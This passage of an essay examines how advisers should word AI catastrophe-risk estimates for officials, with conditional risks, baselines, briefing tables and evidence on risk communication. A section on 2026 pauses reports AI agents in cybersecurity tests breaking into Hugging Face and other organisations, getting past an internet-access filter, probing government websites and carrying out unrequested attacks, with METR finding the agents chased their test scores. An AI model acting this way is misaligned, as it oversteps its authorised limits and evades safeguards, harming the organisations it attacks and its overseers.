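Some changes fit neither group. In his 2024 talk, Ord described how leading AI developers had moved from systems that learn by playing games to systems that learn from vast amounts of human writing. The newer systems have much more information about human values and don't have to act as independent agents, so the scenario he had focused on in *The Precipice* no longer directly applied. The technology had changed, and a government couldn't take credit for that. The change wasn't a response to his warning, nor did it show that he had been wrong about the older systems.

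### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

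In September OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training and other work in which its most capable models use tools. News agencies disagree about the reason. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

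A year without an AI disaster in 2027 would not be strong evidence that the warnings were exaggerated or that the pauses worked, though some people will make each claim. Hall gives an 80% chance that there will be no catastrophe by 2050 even without new action, so he would expect a quiet year anyway. A two-week pause at one company also can't remove much risk by itself. Its value depends on what the company fixed during it and whether the fixes lasted.

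The incidents themselves are better evidence. People had warned for years that capable agents would break rules to reach a goal, and these agents did. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded in August that the agents' main goal seemed to be finding out how the test scored them. This supports the early steps of the warning, but it doesn't show that the chance of extinction is 10%, because killing everyone would take far more than breaking into a company's computers.

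Comparing companies that paused with companies that carried on will be hard. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped because their models had done something alarming, so a rival that carried on without incident may have had less capable models or weaker monitoring. It may also have copied the safeguards the others developed.

OpenAI could better judge whether its new safeguards lowered the risk by repeating its tests on GPT-6.1 Astra with and without them. If the model keeps to its limits only with the safeguards on, they have lowered the risk. If the original test turns out to have been faulty, the risk was lower all along. Britain's AI Security Institute has published half of such a comparison for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. *The Next Web* reported in September that, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters off, the model carried out an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs. An official would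 also need the figure with the filters on to know how much they help.

### Warnings that speed up a race

A warning can also increase the danger. Merton describes two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each treats the other's defensive moves as a threat and builds up its own forces, so the expectation of war helps to cause it. Something like this happened with the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs and that Germany might be interested. Fear of a German bomb helped drive the American project, although Germany never came close to building one.

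Anyone who warns that AI could kill everyone is also telling people that it could be extremely powerful, and some of them will want it for that reason. In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about advanced AI, had done more than anyone else to speed it up. He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman's account is firsthand evidence, but he had reasons to enjoy saying this about one of his fiercest critics, and nobody can know how fast the field would have grown otherwise.

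Publishing a warning can change the conditional risks as well as the chance of a strong government response. Suppose the risk is 5% with a strong response and 20% without one, and that before the warning a strong response has a 20% chance. The total risk is then 17%. If the warning raised the chance of a strong response to 50% and changed nothing else, the total would fall to 12.5%. But suppose it also makes rival companies hurry, which raises the risk to 9% with a strong response and 26% without one. The total is then 17.5%, slightly higher than if the adviser had not published the warning, even though the government is much more likely to act.

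Whether a warning leads to caution or to a race depends partly on what people expect others to do. Palacio-Vera divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy are hermits, and depositors who join a bank run are trackers. If AI companies are mostly trackers, a widely believed forecast that everyone will race could make them race, and one that everyone will slow down could make them slow down.

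In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to coordinate on the speed of progress and promised to let outside evaluators work inside his company. Altman agreed and said OpenAI would let in evaluators too, which is how a tracker would behave. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, even though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. Letting in evaluators is much less of a sacrifice for a company than falling behind, so Altman's promise is weak evidence that OpenAI would match a slowdown.

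### Announcing the catastrophe as certain

In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002, "For an enlightened catastrophism"), the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argues that people can know a catastrophe is coming without believing it. He thinks that describing it as only one of several possible futures lets them assume they will escape, so they don't act. He recommends treating the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, so that people will do what is needed to prevent it.

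Dupuy knows that this is paradoxical, because if the warning works, the future it described never comes. The biblical prophet Jonah had this problem when he announced the destruction of Nineveh, whose people repented and survived. Dupuy looks for a picture of the future that is frightening enough to make people act and remains believable after they do, with the catastrophe still possible through some accident. This is close to what Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon were looking for, although Dupuy doesn't think of it as finding the right probability.

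The invented government shows why an adviser might be tempted to exaggerate. If she accurately announces a risk of 12.5%, the risk stays at 12.5%. If she falsely announces 100% and ministers believe her, the strong response is certain and the risk falls to 5%, which is 7.5 percentage points lower.

But it works only while ministers believe her. When the catastrophe she called certain doesn't happen, they may halve her next estimate. A warning of 20% would then have the effect of a warning of 10%, and the risk would be 14% instead of 8%. Some evidence suggests that false alarms do this kind of damage. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false. Later research on whether people ignore tornado warnings after false alarms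 has had mixed results. Also, a tornado warning proves right or wrong within an hour, while a warning about AI may take decades.

Announcing that a catastrophe is certain has another drawback, even if ministers never lose trust in the adviser. A certain catastrophe will happen whatever they do, so a minister who takes the adviser literally should conclude, like Costa, that no response makes any difference, and save the money. To persuade the minister to act, the adviser has to explain that the strong response would reduce the risk to 5%, which contradicts the claim that the catastrophe is certain.

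## Wording an estimate so that the effect of a policy is visible

An adviser who wants ministers to act doesn't have to call a catastrophe certain. She can tell them what the risk would be with and without a policy, and both figures stay right even if ministers change their plans on hearing them. Ministers can't work out either figure from "there is a 13% risk of catastrophe". To show what a policy would achieve, the adviser has to give them six things:

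1. the outcome, and the date by which it might happen
2. the baseline, which is the set of laws and company practices she assumes will continue, with the date on which she listed them
3. the risk under that baseline
4. a named policy, and the risk with that policy in force
5. the chance that governments will do something comparable anyway
6. how far experts disagree, about the policy's effect as well as about the risk

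Hall and Novak's "modest" and "strong" responses are too vague for this purpose, because nobody could tell later whether they had happened. The modest response could instead mean that every country with a leading AI company requires outside tests of the most capable models before release. The strong response could add a licence for each model, which a regulator can refuse or withdraw.

Hall, Novak, Costa and Lind all give 13% as their unconditional estimate, so reporting a range around that figure would unintentionally hide how much they disagree about the strong response.

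### The 13% rewritten

If Novak had time for only one sentence, she could say:

> If governments and companies do no more than they do today, there is about a 20% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. Testing and licensing the most capable models would cut that to about 5%.

In a written briefing she has room for the rest:

> We estimate a 20% chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 if governments and companies add nothing to the laws already passed and the safety practices companies follow on 1 October 2026. If every country with a leading AI company required outside tests and licences for the most capable models, the chance would be about 5%, or 15 percentage points lower. We see a 20% chance that these countries will require both and a 50% chance that they will require only the tests, so our overall estimate is 13%. Of the four advisers we asked, two agree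 with these figures. One thinks the tests and licences would make no difference, and one thinks they would add 10 percentage points to the risk by driving developers into secrecy.

A table lets the official compare the options.

| What governments do | Chance of the catastrophe by 2050 | Reduction from no new action | Chance that they do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 20 in 100 | None | 30% |
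| Outside tests | 12 in 100 | 8 points (two fifths) | 50% |
| Outside tests and licences | 5 in 100 | 15 points (three quarters) | 20% |
| All things considered | 13 in 100 | Leave blank | |

The reduction in the last row is blank because an official might mistake "7 points" for the effect of a policy.

Novak writes "would" because both risks depend on a choice that nobody has made yet, and "will" would make the 20% sound like a prediction. She puts the condition before the number so that anyone quoting the sentence from the start has to include it. She also avoids the usual phrase "if no further action is taken", which doesn't specify who would act. Putting the condition in an adjective is even riskier, because a reader can take "the danger from unregulated AI" as a condition or as a description of AI today.

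### A published finding rewritten

News reports and essays often cite the 2022 forecasting tournament as showing that AI experts put the risk of extinction at 3%. A more careful version would be:

In a 2022 tournament, before ChatGPT's release, the median AI expert gave a 3 in 100 chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25 to 12 in 100. The median among skilled general forecasters was 0.38 in 100, and three quarters of them gave 1 in 100 or less. The question did not specify what governments would do, so these figures don't show how much any policy would help.

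This version gives the outcome, the date and the spread of views. It can't give a baseline, a risk with and without a policy, or the chance of a response, because the forecasters' published medians don't include them. An adviser should tell the official that these figures are missing rather than substitute the MIT study's 44% reduction, which is for a different outcome and an unnamed set of policies.

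### Experiments on wording

Researchers have tested some of these choices, mostly in medicine. If a drug cuts a patient's risk of death from 2% to 1%, a doctor can truthfully say that it halves the risk (the relative figure) or that it saves one patient in 100 (the absolute figure). *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation* reports that clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug when they read the relative figure. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool* reports that lay people and health professionals both find the relative figure larger and more convincing.

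The most direct support for giving officials the risk both with and without a policy comes from earlier reviews summarised in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, which reports a randomised trial on statins. In those reviews, people judged a treatment's effect more accurately when they saw the percentage of patients affected with and without it than when they saw a relative reduction, provided they also had the baseline risk.

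An official who reads only that licences and tests "cut the risk by three quarters" might therefore overrate them. Novak still includes the proportion because advisers may find it easier to agree on. In medicine, relative effects are on average more consistent than absolute ones.

There is also evidence for writing "20 in 100". *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a medical review, concludes that people consistently understand "X out of 100 people like you" more easily than a percentage. It also recommends icon arrays, drawings of 100 figures with some highlighted. Showing an icon array alongside the numbers substantially improves understanding, even among people who are bad with numbers.

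Frequencies help most when someone has to combine several probabilities, such as when working out how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* notes that both doctors and lay people struggle with such problems when given probabilities, and do better with counts of people. An official faces a similar problem if governments pass AI laws mainly when AI looks dangerous. She may find a table of 1,000 imaginary worlds easier to follow than a list of conditional probabilities.

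A format that is easier to understand isn't necessarily neutral. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, 329 people read about a medical test in two formats, once as frequencies and once as odds with likelihood ratios. They found the frequencies easier to understand (a median rating of 19, compared with −15 for the odds), but they rated the test as more accurate when they read about it in odds (8, compared with −12 for the frequencies). The format therefore seems to have affected how accurate they thought the test was.

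These results may also apply less well to AI. A doctor who says "20 out of 100 people like you" can usually point to records of real patients. Novak has no comparable records, because there is only one world to observe, and an official who hears "20 in 100" might think the figure comes from counting cases. She should say that her estimate is a judgement.

None of these experiments seems to have tested officials. In an older one, which Richards Heuer describes in his 1999 book on the psychology of intelligence analysis, researchers asked 23 NATO officers what various expressions of likelihood meant, and the answers varied widely. That is a good reason to use numbers instead of "likely" or "remote", but it doesn't help an adviser decide how to present a baseline. There also seems to be no experiment on whether to write "would" or "will", or on whether to put the condition first. The evidence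 for those choices is a few cases, such as the press reports on the MIT study that began with a number and left out the condition.

Sorensen, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions*, told 1,519 Danes about an imaginary drug against heart attacks. They chose the drug's relative risk reduction at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 60%, and also gave half of the sample the baseline risk. Researchers could test officials in the same way with an imaginary AI law. If support for the law hardly rose between a 10% reduction and a 60% one, the officials would probably be reacting to the word "reduction" rather than to the size of the reduction.

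### When a witness has to give one number

At a hearing, a politician may simply ask a witness for her p(doom), and people can interpret the same answer very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who mention this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, would use that label only for a p(doom) about a thousand times lower.

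Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a similar gap after Evan Hubinger's warning that September. People inside an AI company can use 10% to mean that they are extremely uncertain, but people outside increasingly hear it as a safety warning, as passengers would if Boeing's head of safety told them its next aircraft had a 10% chance of catastrophe.

Novak shouldn't refuse to give a number, because she would look evasive and the committee would find one elsewhere. She could say, "I put the risk at about 20 in 100 if nobody does more than today, and about 5 in 100 if you and the other countries test and license these models." If the chair still insists on a single figure, she can add, "I'd say 13 in 100, but that already allows for a fair chance that you'll act." A reporter may still write that she sees a 20% chance of doom, but anyone who checks the transcript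 will see what she meant.

A witness who hasn't considered how policy affects their estimate should say so. The wording "Over 10%, and I haven't worked out how much of that depends on new laws" would have made Hubinger's figure more useful to senators considering a bill.

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board the same week and came closer to this in a post that Axios quotes. He wrote that "if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment," he expects people to lose control of it permanently. He gives no probability or date, but the condition is hard to drop from the sentence. A senator can also see that the next questions for him are how likely companies are to build superintelligence without more robust alignment and what would stop them.

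### A record that others can judge later

A spoken answer is too short to check decades later, so the adviser should also file a written record. Novak's might look like this.

| Part of the record | Novak's entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 7 October 2026 |
| Outcome | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050. A panel outside government decides whether AI was the cause. |
| Baseline | Laws passed and company practices published by 1 October 2026, with the list attached |
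| Policy | Outside tests and licences, with the draft text attached. The estimate lapses if a leading country repeals them. |
| Risk | 20% if governments add nothing; 5% if they impose the policy, whatever the circumstances |
| Chance of the policy | 20% |
| Early sign | By the end of 2029, an AI system runs for a week on computers its developer doesn't control: 40% with no new action, 15% with the policy |
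| Main reason | Outside testers would find most dangerous models before release |
| What would change her mind | Testers repeatedly miss dangers that appear after release |

Nobody will ever be able to check both the 20% and the 5%, but the early sign, an escaped AI system, is easier to check. By 2030 an official will know whether it happened and can compare the result with the 40% or the 15%, depending on what governments did. One such forecast proves little, but 30 would show whether Novak tends to exaggerate the danger or the benefit of rules. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove her right about 2050, because an AI system escaping is far less severe than a tenth of humanity dying.

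If Novak turns out to be wrong, the stated reason lets her successor see whether the tests failed or the danger came from somewhere else.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think better wording can make these estimates credible. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count similar events, as an insurer does with car accidents, but nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI. She can calculate from a reliable theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the rate of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but no such theory exists for AI. The third way is to rely on her own judgement, and they call the result "feelings dressed up as numbers".

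Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a forecaster's record can show skill at judging very rare events, so an excellent record on other questions may not be reason enough to trust an estimate she doesn't explain. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives an estimate below 1%. Showing that she is the worse forecaster would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

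Their example overstates the difficulty. An examiner could ignore the average scores and look only at events that the forecaster called 1% likely. These would happen about half as often as she said, and roughly 3,000 of them would be enough to show the discrepancy. But that doesn't help much with AI extinction, because nobody can observe 3,000 events that resemble it.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to forecasts of what AI will be able to do, which people can check.

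A product manager at Metaculus replied to them soon afterwards in a personal capacity. She argued that everyone makes forecasts about AI, including people who call the risk negligible, and that numbers make these forecasts clearer. Her best example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. On 15 December 2021 *Foreign Policy* wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't attack, and on 9 February 2022 Al Jazeera ran an article titled "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Metaculus's forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February.

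This shows that a crowd of forecasters can do better than commentators on a question that will be answered in a few weeks. It's weak evidence about forecasts for 2050, and Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasters do well in geopolitics.

The Metaculus employee also shows, partly by accident, that numbers let readers catch mistakes they couldn't catch in words like "negligible" and "more worrying". She imagines a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. He gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one in a thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times his overall estimate.

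Her strongest point is about Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the existential risk. She asks by how much. Their claim is an estimate of a policy's effect, and it has no more past cases or theory behind it than the estimates they reject. A reader of their essay made much the same complaint. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments owe the public an explanation, but governments owe one for a decision not to restrict AI too. A record like Novak's would give the public at least some explanation, because it includes her reasons.

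The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which gives governments no probability of extinction. This is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan had recommended, although the report carries a notice that it doesn't necessarily represent any contributor's views.

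### Estimates of a policy's effect

To estimate how much risk a policy removes, an adviser needs two uncertain numbers, the risk with the policy and the risk without it, but some of her errors affect both. If Novak's estimates are all three times too high, the risk is about 6.7% with no new action and 1.7% with licences and tests. Those measures would then remove 5 percentage points instead of 15, but still three quarters of the risk. So the absolute reduction is at least as doubtful as the risk itself, while the proportion depends mainly on whether the policy works as she expects.

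Evidence on whether AI tools have safeguards is easier to collect than evidence on extinction. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 375 AI tools for biology, which found that only 3% had any safeguards. A regulator could repeat the count after a new rule took effect to see whether companies had obeyed it, and hire people to try to get past the safeguards. Estimating how much the safeguards reduce the chance of an epidemic would still require judgement, but on a narrower question.

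An adviser can also steer an official's decision without writing anything false. Hall can say that the strong response removes 35, 15, 11 or 8 percentage points of risk, depending on the baseline he chooses. He can get similar results by choosing what goes into the package. Suppose the risk is 20% with neither tests nor licences, 12% with tests alone, 9% with licences alone and 5% with both. Tests remove 8 points if they come first but only 4 if licences are already in force, so an adviser can strengthen or weaken the case for tests by choosing which figure to quote.

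The official can prevent most of this by choosing the baseline and the options herself before she sees any estimates. She should then ask for the risk with each measure alone and with all of them together. Ministers have favourite policies too, so the record should include who chose the options and when.

### Ranges, thresholds and scenarios

"Between 5% and 20%" would be a bad summary of Novak's view, because the gap between those figures depends on what governments do, and an official might think it was all scientific uncertainty. Novak should instead give a range for each case, such as 10–35% with no new action and 2–12% with licences and tests. The official still can't subtract one range from the other, because if AI is unusually hard to control, the risk will probably be near the top of both. Novak therefore also has to give a range for the reduction in risk.

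How precise an estimate has to be depends on the decision. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?*, a forum post, asks whether it is enough to know that the risk is above some threshold, or whether we need to know if it is about 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Aryeh Englander, who works on models of AI risk, suggests that an official first identify the thresholds at which she would choose differently, and only then collect a rough range from experts and models. If she would act the same way for any risk between 10% and 90%, and every plausible estimate falls in that range, she doesn't need a more precise one.

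Otherwise she considers whether a better estimate is worth the time and money. If it is, she splits the question into smaller ones for different specialists and repeats the process, which can become a huge task. Englander's own project published a 147-page report that tried to map all the questions behind AI risk, and the map was still incomplete.

His thresholds apply to the risk by default, which isn't enough for choosing a policy. Costa could put the risk at 80% and still reject a law that he thinks wouldn't lower it. The threshold should apply to the number of percentage points a policy removes from the risk. Suppose licences and tests are worth their cost only if they remove more than 2 points. The four advisers' estimates of 15, 15, 0 and −10 average 5 points, which favours adopting the policy. But two of the estimates are below the threshold, and Lind's depends on her belief that strict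 rules would drive developers into secrecy. The official should investigate whether they would before she pays for a better estimate of the total risk.

Someone in an online discussion suggested that researchers ask American national security officials which measures they would support at each level of extinction risk. That would show the officials' thresholds, but the question should also include how much each measure would help.

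Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes asking people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction, instead of their p(doom). This gets to the policy faster, but as one commenter objected, any policy leaves some risk. Two advisers could name the same treaty while one expects it to leave a 1% risk and the other a 40% risk.

Bengio and colleagues discuss disasters mostly without numbers. They write that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly", with some experts finding it implausible and others thinking it likely enough to deserve attention. They also present four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They call all four plausible and give no probabilities. A minister can use the scenarios to check whether a plan would work in each, but she can't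 tell how much to spend on preparing for accelerating progress, because "plausible" could mean 2% or 60%.

They do give probabilities for AI's abilities. Experts saw a 50% chance that AI would score 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on undergraduate-level problems from the FrontierMath mathematics test. Anyone can check these forecasts when the dates arrive, because they specify a score and a year.

A description without numbers can still show an official which part of a risk a policy would reduce. Bengio and colleagues say that for people to lose control of AI, a system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and access to systems where it could do harm. Rules about which AI agents may operate power grids or cloud services would limit that access.

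Bengio and colleagues identify limits on AI's access as a choice for governments but don't estimate how much these limits would reduce the risk of losing control of AI. The superforecasters they cite could do so by estimating the risk with and without the limits. They have already answered another question with and without a condition. They gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it recently made in six, and an 18% chance if AI did better than human researchers on projects lasting a month.
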